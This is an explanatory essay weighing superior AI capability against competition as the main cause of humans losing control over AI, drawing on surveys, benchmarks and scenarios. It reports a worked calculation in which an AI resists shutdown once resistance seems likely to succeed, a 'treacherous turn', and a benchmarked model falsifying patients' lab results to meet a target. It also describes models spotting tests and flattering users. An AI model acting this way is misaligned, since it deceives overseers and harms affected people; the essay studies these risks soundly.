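# Loss of Control over AI: Superior Capability or Competition as the Main Cause

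## What losing control means, and what would make something its main cause

People have lost control over AI when they can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems, or the institutions those systems run, and have no clear way to regain that power. Many researchers and several governments treat this as a serious possibility, but they disagree about what would cause it. On the capability view, people lose control mainly because AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them, so that a system with the wrong goals could outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to stop it. On the competition view, people lose control mainly because competing companies, armies and states hand decisions to AI systems, and none can take them back without falling behind the others. Those systems need not be smarter than people in general, since being faster or cheaper may be enough. A third group thinks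 people can keep control in both situations, given enough monitoring and sensible limits.

Which cause people blame affects which remedies they favor. Those who blame capability will want limits on how powerful AI systems become, or proof that the systems are safe first. If they blame competition instead, they will worry that even safe, obedient systems could leave people with no say, and will look for agreements among rivals.

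### Two forms and three grades

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes two forms of loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals, for example by copying themselves to another server before an operator can shut them down. In the passive form, people cede control to AI systems. For example, a ministry might let an AI system decide benefit claims until none of its staff can judge a claim or run the office without the system.

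The active form corresponds only loosely to the capability view, and the passive form only loosely to the competition view. Even without pressure from rivals, people might cede decisions to a brilliant system because they trust its judgement more than their own. And a company under such pressure might give a badly tested system the access it needs to resist shutdown.

Most research concerns the active form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence, confines its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and mentions the passive kind in a footnote. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 experimental studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that rates the quality of the evidence rather than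 the probability of the outcome. They too left out the passive form, so their grade has no bearing on the competition view. Far more papers address the capability side, partly because researchers can test a model for deception in a laboratory but cannot test a society for dependence there.

Definitions can also settle the dispute in advance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collects many of them. One, from a policy plan by the firm Gladstone, describes an AI "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", which makes the capability view true by definition. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets a low bar for severity, covering any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. As Stix and colleagues point out, that arguably includes a coding system that wiped a company's database against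 instructions, although the company easily regained control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a still broader definition, in which control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, even if no AI system gains control of anything. This usefully corrects the idea that an AI must take control for people to lose it, but it also makes loss of control so common (it has "existed for a long time", the paper says) that the competition view would be too easy to support. The definition at the start of this section allows any route to the loss of control but requires that people have no clear way to regain it.

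Losses differ in degree as well. Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They placed each on two scales: severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then proposed three grades:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they adapted from a United States government threshold for national-level events.
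- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the standard example, and 4 of the 12 scenarios end there.

This scale fits the competition view poorly. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so no scenario could score high on one and low on the other. Yet a passive loss of control might be low in severity and high in persistence, if AI-run firms and ministries produced more wealth every year and nobody could redirect them. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accommodates it better, because its taxonomy is based on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.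 The paper also notes that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction. The dispute over causes is about losses this hard to reverse.

### Capability, alignment and the number of powers

Capability here means the ability to accomplish goals, which is how Song and colleagues define intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and science. The capability view does not strictly need superintelligence. *Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, argues that an AI system becomes uncontrollable once it has the specific abilities it needs to overcome human intervention, such as hacking, manipulating people or preventing them from coordinating. This is still a capability argument, because the system prevails by being better than people at the abilities that decide who keeps control, even if it is weaker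 at others.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want. Unless stated otherwise, those people are its owner or user. Uuk and colleagues, who consider control from the developer's side, hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, since good safeguards might contain a misaligned system. The competition view depends on the difference between control by the developer or owner and control by everyone else. A thousand firms might each own a perfectly obedient system and still, together, move the economy in a direction that none of the owners chose.

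A unipolar world has one dominant AI system or AI-equipped power, while a multipolar world has several of comparable strength. O'Connell and colleagues count any number of AI systems as one if they all pursue the same overall goal. That seems right, because the number of separate aims is what matters. They also expect multipolar worlds to be unstable, with the fastest-improving AI overtaking the rest, but that prediction is contested and isn't part of the definition.

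### Two kinds of competition

A development race is rivalry among companies or states to build more capable AI first. Deployment rivalry is competition among organisations that already use AI, and among their systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both pressures. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. An organisation that deploys AI may save money or time by dropping safeguards, such as limits on what the system can access.

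Suppose every laboratory stopped training new models. The race to develop AI would end, but banks, retailers and armies would go on using the models they had, and those that let their systems act without waiting for approval might still gain on those that did not. Now suppose instead that a single world laboratory, with no rivals, built a superintelligence. There would be no competition in developing or using AI, but the capability view would still predict a loss of control.

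Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating superior capability and competition as one cause. If a race pushes a company into releasing a superintelligent system that it cannot control, both sides can cite the case, because the race explains why the system exists and its superior capability explains why nobody can stop it. The competition view's distinctive claim is about deployment. AI Impacts, a research group, lists this as a separate scenario, in which competition selects for whatever behaviour survives well, can end in outcomes that no party wants, and may be intensified by AI.

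### Four questions that people run together

People often picture the capability view as one superintelligent machine that plots against people and takes control overnight. They often picture the competition view as many ordinary systems that gradually displace people without any human or machine intending it. These pictures differ in four ways, which can also be combined differently: whether the systems are smarter than people, whether there is one or many, whether the loss is sudden or gradual, and whether the systems' behaviour is aimed at escaping control.

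If nearly every hospital and tax office came to depend on one supplier's model, people could gradually lose control to it, even if it were neither brilliant nor hostile. Two armies' automated defences, neither cleverer than a competent general, could escalate a conflict within minutes. People can also cause loss of control on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats loss of control as ranging from accidental to intentional, and warns that people may deliberately release AI systems built to act on their own.

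One route to losing control combines superior AI with competition. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into camps, one of which expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence. Among the routes the paper lists for this camp is a gradual handover of control, especially in military and other competitive settings where leaders fear falling behind less hesitant rivals. The paper classes this route as a danger of superintelligence. A supporter of the competition view would class it as a result of rivalry, and the scenario alone doesn't show who is right.

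People most often confuse the cause of losing control with its speed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have poisoned public debate, household devices have become entry points for attackers, surveillance has spread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and wars follow.

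Kasirzadeh links the speed of a loss of control to its source, with one superintelligence behind the decisive path and many lesser systems behind the accumulative one. But speed and source can vary separately, as her own story helps to show. Rivalry explains only some of what goes wrong there, which includes hostile economic blocs, automated trading, crime and governments spying on their own citizens, and the slow decline ends in a sudden blackout. A superintelligent system could also serve people usefully for twenty years before it first resisted an order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a guide to warning signs, describes a gradual loss as more likely than an instantaneous one. That forecast fits either view, so it is not yet evidence that competition would cause the loss.

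### Three tests of "main cause"

Calling something the main cause may mean that people would have kept control without it. Supporters of the capability view can argue that without superior machines, people could still pass laws, switch systems off or go back to doing the work themselves, even with rivalry at full strength. Supporters of the competition view can argue that without rivalry, the owners of even a brilliant system could have tested it for as long as they liked, or chosen not to build it. This test fails if either factor would be enough on its own. If two arsonists set fire to the same house and either fire would have destroyed it, the test wrongly implies that neither arsonist caused the destruction.

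"Main cause" may also mean a factor that is enough on its own to cause loss of control. By that strict standard, neither capability nor competition qualifies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for an active loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have, or can gain, the opportunity. If all three are necessary, capability alone is never enough. A supporter of the capability view might answer that a superior system would create its own opportunities, and Stix and colleagues do warn that future systems could manipulate users into granting them more access. Competition alone is not enough either, since firms and armies competed for centuries without handing their decisions to machines, because no machine could do the job. The claim worth testing is therefore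 the narrower one that strong competition would be enough once AI systems are good enough to be worth delegating to, even if they are not superior to people overall.

Finally, the main cause may be the factor that is most useful to change. This test can give a different answer from the other two. A house fire needs oxygen, for example, but investigators don't blame the oxygen because removing it isn't a practical way to prevent fires. Stix and colleagues reason this way when they set aside capabilities and propensities, which researchers understand poorly, and concentrate on where people deploy a system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. The answer also depends on who is acting. A company can hold back its own model but cannot remove its rivals, whereas two governments with a treaty might be able to limit both capability and competition.

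The table gives the predictions of the simplest version of each view. "Superior" means more capable than the people in charge, including at strategy, and "competition" means rivalry in deploying AI.

| Case | Capability view | Competition view | View that people can keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI superior, competition strong | People lose control, and rivalry hastens it | People lose control, because holding back costs more than ever | The hardest case: people keep control if safeguards are cheap enough for rivals to maintain |
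| AI superior, competition weak | People lose control unless they solve alignment first | People mostly keep control, since owners can wait, test and refuse | People keep control through monitoring, restricted access and slow deployment |
| AI not superior, competition strong | People make costly mistakes but can take decisions back | People lose control gradually, since no rival can afford to take decisions back | People keep control through law, liability and human review |
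| AI not superior, competition weak | People keep control | People keep control | People keep control |

Only cases in the two middle rows can distinguish the capability view from the competition view. After a catastrophe in the top row, both sides could claim to have been right. Evidence from existing technology comes almost entirely from the third row, because no system yet surpasses people at nearly everything, including strategy. If people have usually managed to take back decisions in third-row cases, that counts against the competition view, but it doesn't show that they could do so in the second row.

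### How the dispute arose

The argument goes back to a debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued that a single AI project could enter a cycle of self-improvement and overtake the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson replied that improvements come piecemeal and spread between firms, so AI would develop within a competitive economy with no single winner. He did not present this as a disaster. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then made Yudkowsky's side the standard one. It describes a first superintelligence that gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all others together. The book also includes a fairly bleak chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which there is no single winner.

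The competition view took its present shape later. In 2021 the researcher Andrew Critch described multipolar failures driven by "robust agent-agnostic processes", such as market pressure, which continue in the same direction whichever agents carry out the steps. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues used the name "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. In Chin and colleagues' summary, incentives pull the economy, culture and the state away from what people prefer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites that work and lists gradual, systemic change as another route to losing control.

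### What researchers expect

Opinion in the field was already moving before Critch's essay appeared. In August 2020 three researchers sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among possible explanations:

- a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world
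- many AI systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some influence
- a war that AI makes worse
- deliberate misuse

The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. But respondents disagreed sharply. For every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. And 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since entering the field.

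That last figure is the most direct evidence here on the classic form of the capability view, but it is weak. Respondents may have shifted towards scenarios with several capable systems rather than scenarios driven by competition. No option described rivals handing over decisions to AI, although the scenarios about war and easily measured goals come close.

Larger polls have been less informative on this point. AI Impacts polled 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, objected that the questions presupposed the danger. The poll also asked for a single number covering every route to that outcome, so the answers don't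 show which causes researchers thought more likely. Many AI experts may not have weighed the routes at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of those surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to the capability view and holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

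In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit of leaders in existential-risk work gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers had selected them for their involvement in the subject, so the estimate is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. They leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. These answers may reflect which problems respondents thought were neglected more than which they thought were likely. The published results include no question about competition as a cause. One respondent still cited both competition and superior capability, without ranking them, writing that competition between companies and countries means that someone builds superintelligence,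 and that people could not keep control of something so much more capable than themselves.

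## The case that superior capability is the main cause

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out most of the capability view. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the essay *The Problem* (2024) state it more bluntly. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. The argument has four premises: AI will go well beyond human ability, very capable AI will pursue goals, training will not reliably give it the goals its developers intended, and people will lose a conflict with a much more capable opponent. The conclusion depends on all four. For example, someone who thinks training reliably gives AI the intended goals has little reason to fear a very capable AI.

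### The four premises

Nothing known about computers suggests that AI must stop improving once it matches people. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can often enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. Its main historical example is the board game Go, in which programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. Go is an unusually favourable example, though. In chess, programming and essay writing, AI systems spent years within the human range. That isn't evidence that AI must stop there, but slower progress would matter later in the argument, because several years with AI of roughly human ability would give researchers time to study it and use it for safety work.

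A system has a goal, in the sense used here, if it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about a particular result, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps, so Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to say that it "wants" to win. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains their view that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things in this sense, and that businesses will pay for agents that keep going when something gets in their way. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts an example from the book. OpenAI's o1 model was taking a hacking test, and the organisers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found a way to start the server itself, which nobody had trained or asked it to do, and finished the task. This is only an anecdote, but it's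 hard to see how any system could complete long tasks without some persistence of this kind.

Most of the disagreement is about training. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, not from engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will act in an unfamiliar situation. The process rewards good behaviour during training, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food. People acquired a taste for sweetness, and once they had the technology they made sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. An AI trained to win people's approval might likewise end up pursuing something that only coincided with approval during training. Greater intelligence wouldn't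 correct the mistake if Bostrom is right that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, check its progress and change course. Selective breeding may be a closer comparison, and breeders have produced reliably friendly dogs. One reply is that breeders start with an animal whose basic character they already know and change it in small steps, whereas AI developers know much less about what they are starting with. Neither comparison settles much, and experiments on actual models are a better guide.

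Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI with the wrong goals would win a conflict with people for the same reason that Stockfish beats every human chess player. A spectator can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The AI could think faster than people, work without rest and copy itself in minutes. In the book's illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes its safeguards, starts a pandemic and develops technology that people cannot match. People also dispute whether superior intelligence reliably yields power.

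### Why most goals favour resources and staying switched on

An AI could have reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't hate people or fear death. Suppose a company gives an AI a long research project, and the AI does whatever makes the project most likely to succeed. The project has an 80% chance of success if the AI keeps running, and a 10% chance if people switch it off and finish the work themselves. If the AI resists and fails, they abandon the project and the chance is zero. If resistance works with probability *r*, resisting gives the project a success chance of 0.8 × *r*, while complying gives it 0.1. Resisting is therefore better for the project whenever *r* is above 12.5%.

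This calculation is the same for any project. An AI would have a similar reason to resist people changing its goal, since with a new goal it would stop working towards the old one. It would also have reason to seek money, computing power and influence, because they help with almost any project. This is the instrumental convergence that most of the surveyed experts had never heard of. People would suffer from it as a side effect, much as orangutans lose their forests to people who feel no hostility towards them.

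The calculation also shows why people who hold this view put little trust in the good behaviour of weak systems. The AI in the example complies when its chance of resisting successfully is 5% and resists when that chance is 50%, although its goal is the same in both cases. Bostrom called this change of behaviour a "treacherous turn".

But the calculation assumes that only the outcome of the project counts. If training had also given the AI a strong enough tendency to obey an order to stop, it would comply at any value of *r*. An AI whose task ends within days would also have little use for a power station. MIRI replies that customers want AI for long and difficult tasks, and that developers don't know how to train an AI to obey in every situation. Much of the case for instrumental goals therefore depends on the premise about training.

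### How AI research by AI could create a decisive lead

One AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, on the usual explanation, if AI takes over AI research. A company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as it had chips for. The copies would build a better AI, which would do the next round of research faster. This speed-up would make a small lead much more valuable. If the leading project is three months ahead and its research speeds up tenfold, it makes two and a half years of progress at the old pace before the other project reaches the point where the speed-up began.

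MIRI takes the idea much further by imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which would fit about two hundred years of thought into each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up as much.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, doubts that a single AI would pull so far ahead, because extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, physical limits constrain hardware, and the gaps between competitors are small. Researchers have also been using AI tools to work faster for some time without a sudden jump in progress, and the field may need some of that help just to maintain its present rate. These are good reasons to expect several powerful AI systems instead of one, but they are weaker objections to the capability view as a whole. If none of the systems had the goals people intended, having several might not help,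 although people disagree about whether the systems would restrain one another.

### Why competition ranks second

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge competition, comparing AI companies to rivals climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Competition explains why the companies hurry but not why the top rung explodes. So the book's central claim covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

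On the capability view, the world's only AI laboratory, with careful managers, plenty of money and no deadline, would still lose control of its AI if it used today's methods. This is because training would produce unintended goals, and the laboratory would have tested only systems too weak to take over.

This is the best argument for ranking capability first, but it overlooks that a developer without rivals could wait. It might spend fifty years improving its techniques before going any further. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an online essay, argues that the book's central sentence is probably false if read literally. The discussion of the essay covers a safe route to superintelligence in which a billion very smart humans, running at a hundred times normal speed, do the work. One reader replied that this differs little from pausing now and letting ordinary people take longer.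 If that is right, a developer mainly needs time, and a race with rivals is one thing that would reduce it.

Supporters of the capability view can answer that time is useless unless the developer can tell when its methods are good enough. The developer could ask weaker AI systems to help with the research. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to offer useful ideas and still safe enough to work with. Kraus's point seems fair, especially if AI stays near the human level for several years.

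Supporters of the capability view also rank competition second because people can recover from the mistakes of weaker systems. If competing hospitals rush a poor diagnostic system into use, patients suffer, but doctors notice, regulators withdraw the system, and the hospitals return to their old methods. Carmakers also recall faulty models. People can usually repair such damage because the system can't stop them, so on this view only superior capability makes a mistake final. Supporters of the competition view doubt that rivals can go back without falling behind. The hospital example doesn't fully resolve this doubt, since it includes a regulator who can make every hospital withdraw the system at once.

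The ranking depends mostly on a strong form of the premise about training, which holds that a developer cannot discover by testing that training has failed until the AI is already able to win. If testing could reveal the failure earlier, the lone developer could find the fault and fix it, however capable the AI was going to be. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strong form by distinguishing AI that people can safely test from AI that could kill everyone. A bank learns little about whether a clerk would rob an unguarded vault by watching the clerk count small change under a camera. Handing over the keys gradually does not help, because at some point the clerk can take the money for the first time.

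Critics accept that the two situations differ but ask why that should make safeguards fail, since a machine built in one country usually works in another. The difference is most worrying if the AI has been behaving well only because resistance would fail, as in the 12.5% example. If it has other reasons for behaving well, it may become powerful enough to take over without anything going wrong. Kraus adds that the book never makes clear why it expects such a sharp break between the two situations. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single point of no return, and that the book discusses nuclear and space accidents without mentioning the reactors and spacecraft that worked.

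### Evidence from models under pressure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated workplace tasks, each with a performance target that conflicted with the task's rules. In one task, a model recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data errors. A panel of AI models graded every run for deliberate violations. The violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs.

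When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own conduct afterwards, seven of the 11 that had committed violations each recognised at least 82% of their violations as unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much of the misconduct. Training had taught the models what the rules required without making them follow those rules reliably, which supports the premise about training.

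The study gives much less support to the idea of an AI with a persistent goal of its own. The models were pursuing targets that people had set, and their behaviour changed greatly with the setting. They broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when checking experimental data for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when doing nearly the same job for a grant renewal. A model with a fixed aim of its own would probably not have been so sensitive to the type of document.

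In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models' errors are. They gave models the same question many times and divided the errors into two parts (error = bias² + variance). A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high bias, as a system steadily pursuing the wrong goal would, while a model whose wrong answers keep changing has high variance. They defined incoherence as the fraction of total error due to variance. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although this latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

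This counts against the capability view, but less than it first appears to. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as total error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.08. Incoherence rises from 0.75 to 0.80, yet both kinds of error have fallen sharply. In addition, most of the tasks were examination questions and coding problems, where a wrong answer usually reflects a lack of knowledge. And AI systems keep getting better at long tasks, which they could hardly finish without staying on task.

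### Does misbehaviour grow with capability?

The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues compared newer and older models from nine product families and found that the violation rate had fallen in five and risen in four. Only the increases for Grok, from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT, from 6.3% to 21.2%, were clearly larger than chance would explain. In three other families, the violations became clearly less severe. The newest models in the comparison date from the first half of 2026, and developers have released more capable ones since.

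Studies of model size don't agree either, partly because they measure different things. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that below a certain size, models become less truthful as their reasoning improves, while above it the two improve together. But a model that scores well on truthfulness tests may still break rules when it would benefit from doing so. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) finds that the wrong kind of further training makes larger models harmful more easily than smaller ones, but that corrective training partly or fully reversed the change in nearly every case.

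*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a score intended to predict loss-of-control risk. The researchers tested 13 models on 29 tasks and rated each model on three factors: motives that depart from what people intend, the capability to do serious harm, and the ability to avoid detection. They then multiplied the ratings. A model rated 0.5 on each factor would score 0.125, and a model with no misaligned motives would score zero, however capable it was. The tested models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

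Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicted failures by running the models through 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only when a model carried out a harmful aim and the monitoring system missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. It dropped to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios. With only 13 models, the larger figure is uncertain, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The researchers also built each scenario by combining features that the score already measures. The result therefore shows that simple tests can predict performance in more elaborate ones, but nobody has checked the score against a real loss of control.

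Capability alone did not explain why some models failed more often than others. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often. In the Qwen models that Huang and colleagues compared, reasoning at length before answering raised ratings for misaligned motives by 18% to 33%. But across all the models, the strongest of those motives were flattering users and favouring the interests of AI. Self-preservation and power-seeking, the motives expected from the argument about instrumental goals, were weaker and varied widely between models. For one model, targeted training and better monitoring together cut the failure rate from 32% to 22%, with little loss of general ability.

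These differences between equally capable models suggest that the developer's choices matter a good deal, which counts against the claim that a careful developer would lose control anyway. A defender of the claim can reply that all these models are too weak to take over, so their good behaviour may not last.

### Are the tests contrived?

Critics often object that such experiments reveal little about ordinary use, because researchers design them to elicit misbehavior. Li and colleagues accept much of this. Their scenarios are synthetic, they deliberately left gaps in rule enforcement, and no human checked the AI panel's grades. They describe the benchmark as a stress test that cannot estimate how often models misbehave at work.

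A stress test can still reveal a real weakness even if its conditions are rare, as crash tests do. Real employers do set targets that their staff cannot meet honestly. The scenarios also did not make violations unavoidable, since one model got through all 40 without a recorded violation. With so few scenarios, however, its true failure rate could still be nearly 9%.

Artificial tests can also make models look safer than they are. Huang and colleagues found that most models were good at recognising when they were under observation, though far fewer acted against the monitoring. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work, which concerns those who see capability as the main cause. A low failure rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety in a model that can tell when it is being tested.

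## The case that competition is the main cause

On the competition view, rivalry can make it too risky to stop using an AI system, even a weak one. A company that goes back to slower human decisions may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and an army that does so may lose a war. People could therefore come to depend on AI systems even though they are still able to switch them off.

### Why neither of two rivals goes back

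Suppose two insurance firms use the same AI to settle claims, and each must decide whether to keep human review of its decisions. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that firm settles claims faster and more cheaply, wins customers and earns 12, while its rival earns 4. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other, both pay for the AI's unchecked mistakes, and each earns 6.

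| The firm's choice | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Keep review | 10 | 4 |
| Drop review | 12 | 6 |
| Drop review and pay a penalty of 3 | 9 | 3 |

Each firm earns more by dropping review whatever its rival does: 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps review, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival drops it. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 6, although both would prefer 10. Neither firm has been foolish, and the AI has only settled claims. A single owner of both firms would keep review in both, for a total of 20 instead of 16 or 12, so in this example rivalry causes the firms to drop review.

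A regulator could reverse the result with a penalty of 3 for dropping review. If the rival keeps review, a firm would then earn 9 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm would earn 3 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. Any penalty above 2 would be enough, but only if the regulator reliably catches offenders and has authority over both firms. If it catches half of them, a penalty of 3 averages 1.5, and both firms drop review again. If the firms are in different countries and only one country has the rule, the firm there keeps review and earns 4 while its foreign rival drops it and earns 12. The regulated firm then has a reason to lobby its government to repeal the rule.

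This is still far from loss of control, because two firms and a regulator have an obvious way to reverse it. Supporters of the competition view therefore have to explain why nobody would impose the penalty, or why it would stop working. They have offered three main explanations: governments can't keep up with the market, governments stop needing their citizens, and competition favours AI that is hard to remove.

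### Pressure that doesn't depend on who gives way

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) compares a robust agent-agnostic process, which keeps its course whoever carries out the steps, to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People at the front can swap places with people at the back, and the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

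In Critch's main story, the Production Web, competing software companies sell an AI management assistant. It analyzes a company's cash flow, work and staff relations, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry and replaces even some chief executives. The most automated companies make deals faster, and they increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities. One of them develops an AI engineer. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the staff at most of these companies, and the former employees have left with generous retirement packages.

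By then the companies can run without outside supplies. They sell people plenty of goods at very low prices, so nobody can easily persuade a court that they are doing harm. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators learn little from auditing them. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people realise that the companies' aims don't include human survival, people depend on the factories for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

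Critch then changes the order of automation, so that AI does the engineers' work first and one of the companies later develops an AI manager. The ending is the same because competition pushes companies to automate whatever work is still slow. If AI engineers can finish a project overnight, a week's wait for a manager to approve the next one becomes the company's main delay, and a rival that removes the delay will gain on it. A company that began with AI managers has the same reason to replace its engineers. A law protecting managers' jobs would affect which jobs companies automated first, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to automate all the others.

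In another variation, the banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow them or lose importance. This is the same problem as with the insurance penalty that applies in only one country, but on a much larger scale. When people ask governments to shut the companies down, no government can do so without fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. A much faster version of the story, in which automated organisations have made deals with almost every major company by day 150, ends the same way.

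In Critch's Flash War story, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to answer any attack with total destruction. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. When the system reports one by mistake, they follow their orders, and the same war follows. Human review fails here because each country decided in advance how its reviewers must respond.

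A human team might still doubt the alarm, so the two versions are probably not equally dangerous. Critch accepts that people could also call either war an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make such a war less likely. But the false alarm is so deadly only because each side has promised to annihilate the other.

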